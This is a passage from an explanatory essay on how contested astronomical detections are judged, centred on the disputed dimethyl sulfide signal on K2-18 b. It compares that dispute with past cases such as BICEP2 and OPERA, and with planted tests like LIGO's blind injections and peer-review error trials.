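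Thorngren and colleagues found the same error in nearly every exoplanet paper that used Bayes factors. Many detections were strong enough to hold up despite the error, but whether results between 2 and 3.5 sigma count as detections now depends on the threshold a reader chooses. For K2-18 b, the model without DMS or DMDS still has a probability of 0.042.

Even the odds depend partly on a choice that has nothing to do with the planet. Before fitting, astronomers have to decide what range of abundances to consider. In later work Madhusudhan's group let a trace gas make up anything from half the atmosphere to one part in $10^{12}$, a range of 11.7 powers of ten, while the largest model that Welbanks and colleagues used went down to one part in $10^{20}$. Nobody could detect such tiny amounts, so the eight extra powers of ten fit the data exactly as well as having no gas at all. But a Bayes factor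 averages over the whole range, so a value of 20 would shrink to

$$\frac{11.7 \times 20 + 8 \times 1}{19.7} \approx 12$$

without any change in the data.

### Whether the spectrum has features

These odds compare one atmosphere with another, so they don't establish that the mid-infrared spectrum has any features to explain. The astronomer Jake Taylor tested this by fitting a flat line to the spectrum, and found no significant departure from it. Welbanks and colleagues also fitted a flat line. They divided each point's deviation from the line by its error, squared the results and added them up. Noise alone should give a total of about 28. They got 29.7, and noise would produce a total at least that high 38% of the time. A second version of the spectrum, produced with different software, gave 32.4, which noise would match or exceed 26% of the time.

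A flat line can pass this test even if the odds favour DMS. The test covers departures of every shape and ignores whether neighbouring points deviate together. Pica-Ciamarra, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in their reply, *A Systematic Search for Trace Molecules in the Atmosphere of Exoplanet K2-18*. DMS would produce one particular shape, and a weak signal of that shape can improve the fit even when a flat line already fits acceptably. Still, when Taylor added simple bumps to the line wherever they fitted best, the improvement had a significance of only about 2 sigma.

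Kevin Stevenson and colleagues questioned the data. They traced systematic errors to individual detector pixels and processed the transit data in eight more ways. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (Tsai, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) compiled versions from that work. Across those versions, the data show only that DMS makes up less than about 1.7% of the atmosphere. That upper limit is well above the 0.001% to 0.1% that Madhusudhan's team inferred.

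Rafael Luque and colleagues produced three further versions of the spectrum, which do not look flat. Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2026), in *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*, calculated that noise around a flat line would produce such large deviations at most about once in a thousand tries. They expected stronger evidence for molecules in these versions, and found it. But a flat line can also fail to fit because the software left in errors larger than the error bars. At the shortest wavelength, Luque's three versions disagreed by as much as 3.7 sigma, so Binet and colleagues dropped that point. Thorngren and colleagues note that versions made from the same light, as these were, should agree much more closely than 1 or 2 sigma.

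The choice of software also affects which molecule seems to be present. Binet and colleagues found that the Bayes factor for 2-butene, a hydrocarbon, ranged from 3 to about 16,000 across five versions of the data from this one transit. For DMS it ranged from 9 to 270. Every version favored DMS over the plain atmosphere, which is some evidence for it, but the factor of 30 between the lowest and highest values is larger than the 20 to 1 odds that began the argument.

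### Other molecules that fit

Welbanks and colleagues asked whether DMS was the best explanation for the features, assuming they are real. They fitted a model with 21 gases, including DMS and DMDS, and then removed one gas at a time to see how much each contributed. No gas reached 2 sigma, and neither did DMS and DMDS together. The data noticeably constrained the abundance of only one gas, propyne, a hydrocarbon that astronomers have found on Titan and all four giant planets of the solar system.

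They then copied the 2025 paper's method, using a model with methane, carbon dioxide and one more gas, and reproduced the 3-sigma result for DMS and DMDS. But when they tried 90 hydrocarbons as the additional gas, every one improved on the model with only methane and carbon dioxide, 59 of them by more than 2 sigma. Propyne gave the largest improvement, 3.1 sigma, which was more than the sulfur gases gave. Many hydrocarbons fit because many molecules containing carbon and hydrogen absorb at similar wavelengths, and these data are too noisy to tell them apart. In some models with water and a few hydrocarbons, adding DMS and DMDS lowered the evidence for the model.

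The mistaken report of water on the same planet arose this way, even though four analyses had put the significance of the water signal at 3.3 to 3.9 sigma. Astronomers cannot avoid the problem by trying every combination of gases, because databases list hundreds of gases, and just ten make 1,024 possible atmospheres and 523,776 pairs of atmospheres to compare.

The claimants could fairly object that the 21-gas model was too large. It fits 33 adjustable quantities to 29 data points, and it will hide weak evidence for any one gas because the other gases can account for the same data. It would be harder for the claimants to object to the 90 smaller models, because those use their own method.

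Pica-Ciamarra and colleagues extended the search to 661 molecules. They added each one in turn to methane and carbon dioxide, and kept those with $\ln B$ of at least 2, or odds of about 7 to 1. Ten molecules met this threshold in both versions of the mid-infrared spectrum. When the team repeated the fits with two more retrieval codes, eight remained, including DMS and propyne but not DMDS, the other molecule in the 2025 claim.

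The team set the threshold for this list at 2, below the conventional 2.5 for moderate evidence, to allow for uncertainty in the calculation. At 2.5, only chloroethane would have passed in both versions with all three codes. The team also acknowledges that it did not correct for having tried so many molecules.

Including rival molecules in the calculation changes the odds for DMS. Thorngren and colleagues compare several models by multiplying each model's prior probability by its Bayes factor, then dividing by the sum of these products. Suppose a reader gives half the prior probability to an atmosphere with only methane and carbon dioxide, and divides the other half equally among the ten molecules. With the figures from one of the codes and one version of the spectrum, the probability of the plain atmosphere falls from 50% to 7%, that of DMS rises from 5% to 6.5%, and the combined probability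 of the other nine molecules rises from 45% to 86%. If the spectrum has features, these data provide almost no evidence about whether DMS causes them.

Equal shares are unrealistic. Several of the rival molecules come mainly from industry or living things on Earth, and the researchers who claim to have detected DMS doubt that K2-18 b has a plausible source of them. An astronomer who agrees can give DMS a bigger share. But the case for DMS then rests mostly on a judgment about the planet's chemistry, and one of the rivals, propyne, has known natural sources.

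### The near-infrared data

A second range of wavelengths might separate the candidates. Schmidt and colleagues reprocessed the 2023 near-infrared observations in 60 ways and ran more than 250 retrievals. They confirmed methane but found no reliable evidence for DMS or carbon dioxide. Renyu Hu and colleagues later added more near-infrared transits and detected carbon dioxide at about 4 sigma, so at least for that gas, the earlier data had been too limited for Schmidt's team to detect it reliably.

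The new transits added less support for DMS. Pica-Ciamarra and colleagues cite Hu's paper as finding a preference for DMS of up to $\ln B = 2.3$. Tsai and colleagues cite it as finding that DMS did not significantly improve the fit, and that methanethiol or nitrous oxide did about as well. The two summaries are compatible because Hu's team tried several models and their results varied. Luque's team fitted the near- and mid-infrared data together and found that the near-infrared data dominated. Their evidence for DMS ranged from none to $\ln B = 2.8$ depending on the software, and ethane was a possible alternative.

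Pica-Ciamarra and colleagues used the 2023 near-infrared data in the last stage of their search. The table gives the range of $\ln B$ across their three codes for some of the molecules.

| Molecule | Mid infrared | Near infrared, no offset | Near infrared, one offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMS | 2.0 to 2.8 | 2.8 to 3.0 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Methacrylonitrile | 2.4 to 2.7 | 1.9 to 2.5 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Chloroethane | 3.1 to 4.4 | −0.1 to 0.2 | −0.4 to −0.1 |
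| Propyne | 2.3 to 3.1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.4 to −0.2 |
| DMDS | 1.8 to 3.5 | 0.7 to 1.0 | −0.3 to 0.0 |

DMS was the only molecule to reach 2 everywhere without an offset, and the team calls it the most promising candidate. With an offset, no molecule reached 2, and methacrylonitrile, an industrial chemical, did slightly better than DMS. The team left the offset out at first because the 2023 hint of DMS had appeared without one. These are the same observations that produced the hint, so DMS was bound to do well in them under the same assumption, and its success at this stage is hardly a new test.

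The rivals that failed are not excluded either, as Pica-Ciamarra and colleagues also acknowledge. For most of them, the largest amount consistent with the near-infrared data is compatible with the amount that would explain the mid-infrared spectrum. Their search ranked the candidates, and the ranking depends on an offset that nobody has measured.

### The survey of ten planets

In September 2026, Madhusudhan's group responded to doubts about noise and systematics by comparing planets. Binet and colleagues collected mid-infrared spectra of ten planets, each from a single Webb transit with the same instrument. K2-18 b, TOI-270 d and TOI-732 c are temperate planets between Earth and Neptune in size. The other seven are hotter and include gas giants and bare rocks. The team reasoned that similar spectral features should appear whatever the planet if the instrument were creating them, and that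 no two planets should match if the features were random noise.

The spectrum of K2-18 b resembled those of the other two temperate planets, TOI-270 d and TOI-732 c. The chance that two random spectra would match as closely was about 2% for K2-18 b and TOI-270 d, about 3% for K2-18 b and TOI-732 c, and 10% for TOI-270 d and TOI-732 c. None of the three matched any of the hotter planets, but three hot giants that all have water in their atmospheres matched each other.

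The team then tested up to 160 molecules against each planet's spectrum. They found complex molecules that improved the fit for the three temperate planets, and concluded that simple gases were enough for the other seven. From both results they inferred that molecules probably cause the spectral features.

This is the best evidence so far that the features are real, but it is weaker than it looks. The group's own two pipelines produced all three temperate spectra in the comparison and none of the spectra of the other seven planets, so anything peculiar to those pipelines could make the temperate planets look alike. The other pipelines did produce features on K2-18 b, but the survey includes no such check for TOI-270 d or TOI-732 c. An instrumental error might also vary with the brightness of the star, so it might not appear on every planet.

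The team's second method, which measured the difference between two spectra relative to their errors, gave a less clear result. K2-18 b was again closest to the two other temperate planets, but those two resembled each other no more than K2-18 b resembled L 168-9 b, a hot rocky planet that may have no atmosphere.

The survey also gives little support to DMS in particular. On K2-18 b, DMS, diethyl sulfide and chloroethane each reached $\ln B = 2$ in all five versions of the spectrum. DMS did not reach that threshold consistently on TOI-732 c and had almost no support on TOI-270 d. No complex molecule reached it in every version on all three planets. If the spectra are alike because the planets share an unusual gas, nobody has identified it.

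On two of the hotter planets, the method favoured molecules that are probably not there. On the gas giant WASP-17 b, sulfuryl chloride passed in both versions of the spectrum, with $\ln B$ of 2.8 to 3.0. Nobody has found this compound in nature, on Earth or in space. Binet and colleagues think silicate clouds are the more likely cause, but their models did not include them, so the signal was attributed to a gas. On WASP-39 b, one version of the spectrum favoured methane at 200 to 1 when the starting model contained only water. That preference vanished when the model also included sulfur dioxide, which near-infrared observations had already revealed on this planet. Those observations had found no methane. The rule that a molecule must pass in every version would have excluded methane, which had odds of only about 2 to 1 in another version, but it did not exclude sulfuryl chloride, whose lowest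 score was higher than that of DMS on K2-18 b.

### Whether DMS would mean life

Even a secure detection of DMS would not establish that life produced it. Seager and colleagues no longer count it as a robust biosignature, because chemists have made it in the laboratory without life and astronomers have found it in a comet and in interstellar gas. Pica-Ciamarra and colleagues reply that none of these sources could supply the amount they infer, which is at least 10 parts per million. The laboratory experiment closest to conditions on K2-18 b produced 0.05 parts per million, 200 times less than that minimum, and needed hydrogen sulfide, which nobody has detected there. A comet's chemistry is also a poor guide to that of a dense, warm atmosphere. Pica-Ciamarra and colleagues add that Seager and colleagues list methanol as having no significant non-biological source, although such sources supply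 more than 10% of the methanol on Earth.

Independent work supports the claimants on this point. Tsai and colleagues modelled the reactions that could build DMS from methane and hydrogen sulfide, and concluded that these are unlikely to make a detectable amount. But the argument has the same weakness as the one for phosphine, because it covers only the reactions that chemists have thought to include.

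The same models raise another problem for the claim. Madhusudhan's team proposes that K2-18 b has an ocean under a thin hydrogen atmosphere, where plankton might live. Starlight would break DMS apart there, and the fragments would form carbon disulfide and acetylene. Tsai and colleagues calculate that an ocean world with about 100 parts per million of DMS should have at least as much of both gases. Nobody has reported either gas on K2-18 b, but the present upper limit on carbon disulfide is about 2%, some 200 times the predicted minimum, so its absence from the data doesn't yet count against DMS. Tsai and colleagues also find that a planet with a deep, gas-rich atmosphere and no DMS fits the existing observations better.

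### Observations that would decide

The two sides are now closer than the headlines of 2025 suggested. Both accept that K2-18 b has methane and that several molecules can explain the mid-infrared spectrum about as well as DMS. Both want more data before anyone identifies the gas. Binet and colleagues have also stopped converting Bayes factors to sigma, and cite Thorngren's paper as the reason. They describe their evidence as "hints of complex molecules". The two sides still disagree about whether the spectrum has features and how much weight to give DMS among the candidates.

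More mid-infrared transits of K2-18 b would address the first disagreement, because real features, unlike random noise, should recur at the same wavelengths. A detector error might also recur, so a detection would be more convincing if the molecule also appeared in the near infrared with the offset left free. Better near-infrared data could also test for propyne, which absorbs there, and tighten the limits on carbon disulfide and acetylene. Tsai and colleagues calculate that lowering both limits to about 100 parts per million would rule out an ocean world with a detectable amount of DMS.

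Webb is scheduled to observe mid-infrared transits of 35 more planets. Three are temperate and similar in size to K2-18 b, so observing them can show whether such planets share these features, especially if groups outside Cambridge process the data. Of the ten planets in the survey, only TOI-270 d is scheduled for another mid-infrared transit observation. Binet and colleagues list none for K2-18 b.

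## Contested detections that later observations settled

The disputes over phosphine and dimethyl sulfide are still open, so nobody can yet tell which side is right. A better instrument, or a closer look at the old one, has settled other contested detections, and a reader can check which signs of the answer were visible beforehand. One of these disputes concerned K2-18 b itself, where for several years most analyses pointed to water.

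### Water on K2-18 b

The Hubble telescope observed K2-18 b crossing its star nine times between December 2015 and May 2018. A pointing fault spoiled the last observation. Two teams separately processed the other eight and published their results in September 2019. Both spectra cover about 1.1 to 1.6 micrometres and show a deeper transit near 1.4 micrometres, where water vapour absorbs light.

In *Water vapour in the atmosphere of the habitable-zone eight Earth-mass planet*, Tsiaras, Waldmann and colleagues (2019) began with five gases and decided that only water stood out. They then fitted three atmospheres in which water was the only absorbing trace gas, compared each with a flat spectrum, and reported a significance of 3.3 to 3.6 sigma. In *Water Vapor and Clouds on the Habitable-Zone Sub-Neptune Exoplanet K2-18b*, Benneke, Wong and colleagues (2019) made a stricter comparison by keeping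 methane and several other gases in both models and removing only the water from one. The data still favoured water by 459 to 1, or 3.9 sigma. The team concluded that methane made up at most 0.248% of the atmosphere and suggested that the planet might have liquid rain.

In a third analysis, *The interior and atmosphere of the habitable-zone exoplanet K2-18b*, Madhusudhan, Nixon and colleagues (2020) also detected water, at 3.25 sigma. They started from Benneke's finished spectrum, so they repeated only the retrieval. They also tried a model without water, which explained the bump with about 8% methane, but the data were 47 times less probable under that model than under the one with water.

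Later that year, Bézard, Charnay and Blain (2020), in *Methane as a dominant absorber in the habitable-zone sub-Neptune K2-18 b*, argued that the bump was mostly methane. They fitted Tsiaras's spectrum with water alone and then with methane alone, and added up the squared deviations in units of the error bars. The totals were 17.7 for water and 18.4 for methane. With ordinary random errors, the ratio of the two probabilities is

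$$e^{(18.4-17.7)/2} \approx 1.4.$$

Tsiaras's 3.6 sigma detection corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 150 for water over a flat spectrum. This is good evidence that the spectrum had a bump, but it says almost nothing about which gas caused it.

Bézard and colleagues calculated that methane dominates the absorption at 1.4 micrometres on small gas-rich planets with effective temperatures below about 600 K. Water's band there is intrinsically about 20 times stronger than methane's, but in thin, cool air the strongest lines already block all the light they can. Most of the remaining absorption comes from weak lines, and methane has far more of those. Water was the natural guess because of its stronger band, and astronomers had learned to read these spectra mainly from hotter planets, where water does dominate.

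Benneke's spectrum was harder to explain without water. Blain, Charnay and Bézard (2020), in *1D atmospheric study of the temperate sub-Neptune K2-18b*, ran a standard retrieval on it and found that the data favoured water by 273 to 1. They replied that the water model fitted suspiciously well, with a total squared deviation of only 8.6 for 20 data points, and that a methane-dominated model still fitted acceptably. This argument is weak by itself, because an overly good fit to water is not evidence for methane. Their better argument was that most of the carbon on a cool, hydrogen-rich planet should be in methane, and they could find no convincing reason for it to be missing. Even so, a reader would have needed prior odds of more than 273 to 1 for methane to side with them, and they conceded that an atmosphere poor in methane was "indisputably a statistically valid" reading.

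Starspots were another possible explanation for the signal, besides methane. Barclay, Kostov and Colón (2021), in *Stellar surface inhomogeneities as a potential source of the atmospheric signal*, simulated 1,000 Hubble data sets for a spotted star, and 40% of random draws from them gave a "detection" at least as significant as the one in the real data.

Bézard and colleagues had written that wavelengths between 1.6 and 3.7 micrometres would distinguish methane from water, and Webb's near-infrared observations of 2023 covered that range. In *Carbon-bearing Molecules in a Possible Hycean Atmosphere*, Madhusudhan, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) detected methane at 5 sigma, with the signal coming from several separate bands, and estimated that it made up around 1% of the atmosphere. They did not detect water, and put its abundance below 0.1% at the heights Webb can observe, though there may be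 more lower down. They also found no significant sign that unseen star spots had distorted the spectrum.

Bézard's models overestimated the water in the upper atmosphere, putting it at 5 to 11%, far above Webb's limit. But the critics had correctly identified the source of the bump and the measurement that would reveal it.

### Why agreement among the analyses did not help

All three analyses that reported water used the same eight Hubble transits, so none had data at wavelengths that Hubble had not recorded. Their odds for water also cannot be multiplied together, because that would count the same data twice. Multiplying Benneke's 459 to 1 by Madhusudhan's 47 to 1, for example, would give an unjustified figure of more than 21,000 to 1.

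Comparing the two 2019 spectra closely would have been more useful than noting that their conclusions agreed. Near 1.19 micrometres, Tsiaras's team measured a transit depth of 2,939 parts per million and Benneke's team measured 2,873. A general offset between the spectra explains about 13 of the 66 parts per million difference, but the remaining 53 are still about twice either error bar. Both teams analysed the same light, so the gap must have come mostly from processing. Blain and colleagues took the mismatch as a sign of additional systematic errors. They also found that the preference for water over methane in Benneke's spectrum came partly from data between 1.15 and 1.20 micrometres. Later Webb measurements differed from two Hubble points at that end of the spectrum by 2 to 3 sigma, and Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that these points may have led the earlier analyses to favour water.

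Results from other planets seemed to support the mistake. Astronomers using Hubble had repeatedly found no methane on cool planets, and theorists had attributed its absence to vertical mixing and tidal heating. Murphy, Beatty and colleagues (2025), in *HST Transmission Spectra of the Hot-Neptune HD 219666 b*, note that astronomers using Webb have since found methane on K2-18 b, GJ 3470 b and TOI-270 d, where Hubble observations had missed it. The amounts are still compatible with those theories. When analysts share a mistake, they make *correlated errors*, and their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

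### Methane on HD 189733 b

In 2008 Mark Swain and colleagues reported methane on HD 189733 b, a hot gas giant, from a spectrum taken with Hubble's NICMOS camera. Water alone could not reproduce the spectrum's shape, but water with about 50 parts per million of methane could.

The camera's sensitivity drifted as Hubble orbited the Earth. To correct for this, the team assumed that the star's measured brightness outside the transit varied linearly with quantities such as the spectrum's position on the detector, and applied that relation to the transit. In 2011 Neale Gibson and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same data with small changes, such as using different orbits to measure the drift, leaving out some of the quantities, or replacing the straight lines with curves. The spectrum changed considerably each time, and their error bars were much larger than the original ones. They concluded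 that the methane signal was unreliable, though they did not rule the gas out.

Other astronomers had already blamed the camera for features of similar size in the spectrum of another planet, GJ 436 b. In 2009 David Sing and colleagues observed HD 189733 b through narrow filters, a method much less sensitive to the drift, and failed to reproduce the water absorption in Swain's spectrum, a 5-sigma disagreement. Webb observations settled the methane question only in 2024, with an upper limit of 0.1 parts per million, about 500 times lower than the original estimate.

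### Gravitational waves and galactic dust

In March 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced that it had detected a swirling pattern in the polarisation of the oldest light in the universe. Gravitational waves from a burst of expansion just after the Big Bang would leave such a pattern. The team put the evidence for the waves at 7 sigma, or 5.9 after subtracting its best estimate of the signal from dust in our galaxy.

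Dust grains emit polarised light too, and can produce the same pattern. Dust is much brighter at higher frequencies, so measurements at several frequencies can help distinguish the two sources, but BICEP2 observed only at 150 GHz. The team knew about the problem and used models to estimate the dust's contribution, one of which relied on preliminary data from a conference slide. Within about two months, outside physicists argued that dust could be bright enough to account for the whole signal. In September the Planck satellite team published measurements at 353 GHz that implied the same, and a joint analysis in early 2015 found no significant evidence for primordial gravitational waves.

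The pattern was real. The Keck Array, a newer set of telescopes at the same site, also detected it at 150 GHz, which ruled out a fault peculiar to BICEP2. But the Keck data could not separate gravitational waves from dust any better than BICEP2's could.

### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos sent 730 km from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory under Gran Sasso in Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The result was based on about 16,000 neutrinos and had a significance of 6 sigma. A supernova seen in 1987 gave astronomers reason to doubt it. The supernova's neutrinos had travelled for about 168,000 years and reached the Earth within hours of its light, but at OPERA's speed they would have arrived about four years early. The comparison was not decisive, because those neutrinos had much lower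 energies.

The team asked other physicists to look for an error and repeated the measurement that autumn with much shorter pulses, which ruled out one suspected cause. The neutrinos were still about 60 nanoseconds early. Then, while checking its timing equipment, the team found a badly connected optical fibre between a GPS receiver and the experiment's main clock. It delayed the clock signal by about 73 nanoseconds, so the recorded arrival times were too early. The repeat measurement had used the same fibre, so it had the same error. A second fault, in the clock's oscillator, had offset about 15 nanoseconds of this error. In 2012 ICARUS, a separate detector in the same laboratory, measured a speed consistent with that of light.

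### Sulfur dioxide on WASP-39 b

The claim that survived was the detection of sulfur dioxide on WASP-39 b, a hot planet about as massive as Saturn. In 2022 Webb's near-infrared spectrograph recorded unexpected extra absorption near 4.05 micrometres, which astronomers attributed to the gas at 2.7 sigma in one of the spectrograph's modes and 4.8 sigma in another. Sulfur dioxide should be very rare on such a planet if the atmosphere is in chemical equilibrium, but models showed that starlight could produce several parts per million of it from water and hydrogen sulfide.

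One small feature is weak evidence for a gas, but sulfur dioxide should also absorb between 7 and 9 micrometres. In 2024 Diana Powell and colleagues reported it there using Webb's mid-infrared instrument. According to Pica-Ciamarra and colleagues, the significance ranged from 2.5 to 4.2 sigma depending on the software. Binet and colleagues point out that this is comparable to the mid-infrared evidence for dimethyl sulfide on K2-18 b. The case for sulfur dioxide is stronger because astronomers already knew from the near-infrared feature which gas to look for, and the amounts inferred from the two wavelength ranges agree.

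### Which signs were useful

| Claim | Stated strength | What settled it | Had anyone named the right explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water on K2-18 b | 3.3 to 3.9 sigma | New telescope, wider wavelengths | Yes, methane |
| Methane on HD 189733 b | About 50 parts per million, from the spectrum's shape | Reanalysis, then a new telescope | Yes, the camera |
| Gravitational waves in BICEP2 data | 5.9 to 7 sigma | New instrument, higher frequency | Yes, dust |
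| Faster-than-light neutrinos | 6 sigma | Equipment check, then other detectors | No |
| Sulfur dioxide on WASP-39 b | 2.7 to 4.8 sigma | New instrument, other wavelengths | The claim was right |

The stated significance did not predict which claims would hold up. The two claims with the highest significance were both wrong, because the calculations assumed that the dust model and the clock were right.

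New data were a better sign only when they came from a measurement that did not share the suspected weakness. The Keck Array observed at the same frequency as BICEP2, and OPERA's second run used the same fibre, so neither could reveal the mistake. Reanalysis worked for HD 189733 b because the weakness was in the processing, which a second team could redo. Bézard's reanalysis had more limited success, showing that one of the Hubble spectra could not distinguish two gases. In both cases, a new observation was needed to establish what was in the atmosphere.

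In three of the four failures, a named alternative explanation was a warning sign. But critics can propose an alternative to almost any claim, and the star spots proposed for K2-18 b turned out not to be needed to explain the signal. Methane and dust deserved more attention because there were independent reasons to expect both, and critics could show that each might produce the whole signal. It was also clear which wavelengths or frequencies would settle each case.

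Five cases are too few to show how reliable any of these signs is. If critics named the right alternative before half of all failures, a random sample of four failures would still include at least three such cases 31% of the time. The sample is also hand-picked. Physicists remember BICEP2 and OPERA because strong claims failed in public, while most detections that hold up attract little attention, so the four failures in five cases don't measure how often detections fail. The table also cannot include disputes that no instrument has yet resolved, which may be the hardest kind. Estimating an error rate would take a full count of right and wrong claims, which is easier to get when someone has secretly planted the signals.

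## Tests of scientists and reviewers with a known answer

Physicists searching for gravitational waves, the faint stretching and squeezing of space from colliding stars, have planted fake signals in their own data to see whether their colleagues would find them. Medical editors have planted errors in manuscripts to see whether reviewers would catch them. In a *planted test*, the organisers know the answer and the people doing the vetting do not, so the organisers can count how often the vetting works.

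### The signal in the envelope

LIGO's two detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy search for gravitational waves. For their 2009 to 2010 run, the analysts agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add fake signals by moving the detectors' mirrors. The number of fakes, which could be zero, went into a sealed envelope.

On September 16, 2010, both LIGO detectors recorded the rising chirp of two dense stars spiralling into each other. It was 15 times the noise at Hanford and 10 times at Livingston. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, explain how the analysts worked out whether noise could have done this. They shifted one detector's data in time against the other's, by more than a wave needs to cross the distance between them, so that any remaining match had to be an accident. Repeating this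 with every possible multiple of five seconds turned four months of data into the equivalent of 200,000 years. Five accidental matches were at least as strong as the candidate. The analysts were searching six categories of event at once, which multiplies the chance of a false alarm by six:

$$\frac{5}{200{,}000\ \text{years}} \times 6 \approx \frac{1}{7{,}000\ \text{years}}.$$

They also had to deal with a loud burst of noise at Livingston nine seconds before the stars merged. Such bursts occurred 10 to 30 times a day, and this one ended before the chirp began, less than four seconds before the merger. Removing the burst from the data made no difference.

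Everyone knew the event might be fake, but according to LIGO's account, they treated it as real. They asked telescopes to look for an afterglow, wrote a paper announcing the first direct detection of gravitational waves, and had a separate committee check the work. They voted unanimously to publish. On March 14, 2011, the collaborations opened the envelope and learned that the signal had been planted.

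An answer key can also be wrong, as it was here. The analysts had inferred two black holes in the direction of Canis Major, while the envelope described a neutron star and a black hole elsewhere in the sky. The team that planted the signal had used old software with an outdated model of the wave and a sign error at one detector. These mistakes emerged within hours and were corrected only because the analysts' results didn't match the key.

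### What the exercise could certify

The test covered the whole chain from the mirrors to the vote, which few tests of scientists do. But it was a single trial, so even a procedure that fails two times in three could have passed it. LIGO's earlier record adds little evidence. The previous run had two blind injections, and *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) concludes that the team would probably have pursued one of them as a candidate, but that conclusion came after the answer was known.

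A more serious gap is that nobody planted a fault that could be mistaken for a wave. The injected signal imitated a merger of the kind the analysts were looking for, so the exercise tested whether they would miss a real event, but hardly tested whether an unfamiliar fault could fool them. BICEP2 and OPERA failed because they mistook something else for a discovery. The time shifts do give the analysts data in which the right answer is "no", but only for noise that strikes the two sites independently. To rule out a disturbance that reached both sites at once, such as an earthquake or a magnetic storm, they had to rely on seismometers, magnetometers and other monitors.

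The possibility of a fake also changed how people behaved. According to slides from LIGO (2017), it gave every scientist a reason to doubt whatever they believed about an event. When the first real gravitational wave arrived in September 2015, a scientist quoted in LIGO's *New Territory* immediately concluded that it was a fake somebody had injected without marking it.

One such signal went unmarked for almost two decades. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, ran modern software on LIGO's old data and found what looked like two neutron stars merging in June 2007. Their software estimated that noise would produce something as convincing less than once in a billion years. Only the Livingston detector had been running, and the older software ignored events seen by a single detector. The team eventually found the signal in the channel that drives one of the detector's mirrors, so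 it was an injection that no list had recorded.

The two next-best candidates in the same search had false-alarm rates of roughly one in 45,000 years and one in 15,000 years, and the mirror channels showed no signal at either time. Fong and colleagues draw no conclusion about what these two candidates are. The team identified the June 2007 event only because it could look up what had been done to the mirrors.

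### Injection and recovery

Secret injections are rare, but astronomers routinely plant signals openly. They add fake signals of known strength to real data, run the normal analysis, and count how many they recover. The fraction recovered at each strength measures the search's sensitivity. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes two versions. Hardware injections move the mirrors, which also tests the instrument. Software injections go directly into the recorded data, so they are practical to repeat many times. The artificial lines that the JCMT-Venus team inserts into its spectra are software injections.

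Without this check, we can learn little from a search that finds nothing. Suppose injections show that a search would catch any merger within a volume $V$ during a time $T$. If mergers happen at a rate $R$, the expected number is $R \times VT$, and the chance of seeing none is $e^{-RVT}$. That chance falls to 10% when $RVT = 2.3$, so a team that saw nothing can exclude rates above $2.3/VT$ with 90% confidence.

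Injections can also reveal differences that a single summary figure does not show. At the threshold used for setting such limits, Fong and colleagues found the modern software no more sensitive than the old. At a much stricter threshold, one false alarm in 7,000 years, the modern software would detect about 55 times as many mergers as the old. A recovered signal may also differ in strength from the one injected. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (2016) reports an injection that should have measured 22.1 and 13.4 times the noise in the two detectors, but measured 16.1 and 10.9 because of a burst of noise shortly afterwards.

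An injected signal tests only the stages of analysis after the point where it is added. Adding the signal of a fake gas to the finished spectrum of K2-18 b would test the retrieval but not the processing that produced the spectrum. Injections are also limited to signals that somebody thought of simulating.

### Manuscripts with deliberate errors

Reviewers for scientific journals have done worse than LIGO's analysts. In 1998 Fiona Godlee of the medical journal BMJ and two colleagues reported that they had inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The median reviewer among the 221 who replied found two errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names from the reviewers, or requiring reviewers to sign their reports, made no significant difference.

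Schroter, Black and colleagues ran a larger trial at the same journal to find out whether training helps. They sent some reviewers to a workshop, gave others a package to study at home, and left a control group untrained. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008) analyses which errors the trial's 607 reviewers caught and missed. Each of the three papers contained nine major and five minor errors, and between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. On average they found between 2.6 and about 3 of the nine major errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on academic publishing, cites this result as evidence that peer review routinely misses serious mistakes.

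According to a summary of the trial by ASAPbio, a nonprofit that promotes open peer review, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group straight after training, but the advantage was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, which might mean they had become better at spotting flaws or only harsher. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

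Journals usually ask more than one reviewer, but this helps less than it seems to because some errors are harder to see than others. If each reviewer independently had a 30% chance of catching any given major error, three reviewers together should catch $1 - 0.7^3$, or 66%, of them. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 55% chance of catching each error in one half of the set and a 5% chance in the other half. The average is still 30%, but three reviewers would catch only 53% of the errors, and most of those would be easy ones.

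A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can reject the paper and may not look for the other eight, so the error count understates how often review would stop a bad paper. But every planted error was in the text, whereas no reviewer could have found OPERA's loose fibre by reading the manuscript. Editors can run the same test on AI reviewers more cheaply.

### Many teams, one dataset

Sometimes the organisers of a study don't know the right answer but can measure how much the people analysing the data disagree. In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported a study in which 70 teams analysed the same brain scans. The scans, described in *fMRI data of mixed gambles*, came from 108 people making decisions about gambles. Each team had to say whether the scans supported nine hypotheses, for example that activity in a certain region rises with the size of a possible gain. *The Failure of Blobology*,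 a critical commentary, lists the share of teams answering yes. The share was 84% for one hypothesis and about 6% for the one with the least support, but between a fifth and a little over a third for five others.

On a question where 37% of teams said yes, two teams picked at random would agree only 53% of the time, about as often as two coin flips. If the question had a definite answer, either 37% or 63% of the teams got it wrong. Disagreement therefore gives a minimum error rate but no maximum, since all 70 teams could agree and be wrong, as the three analyses that found water on K2-18 b were.

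In the best-known study of this kind outside neuroscience, published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card to nearly three times the odds.

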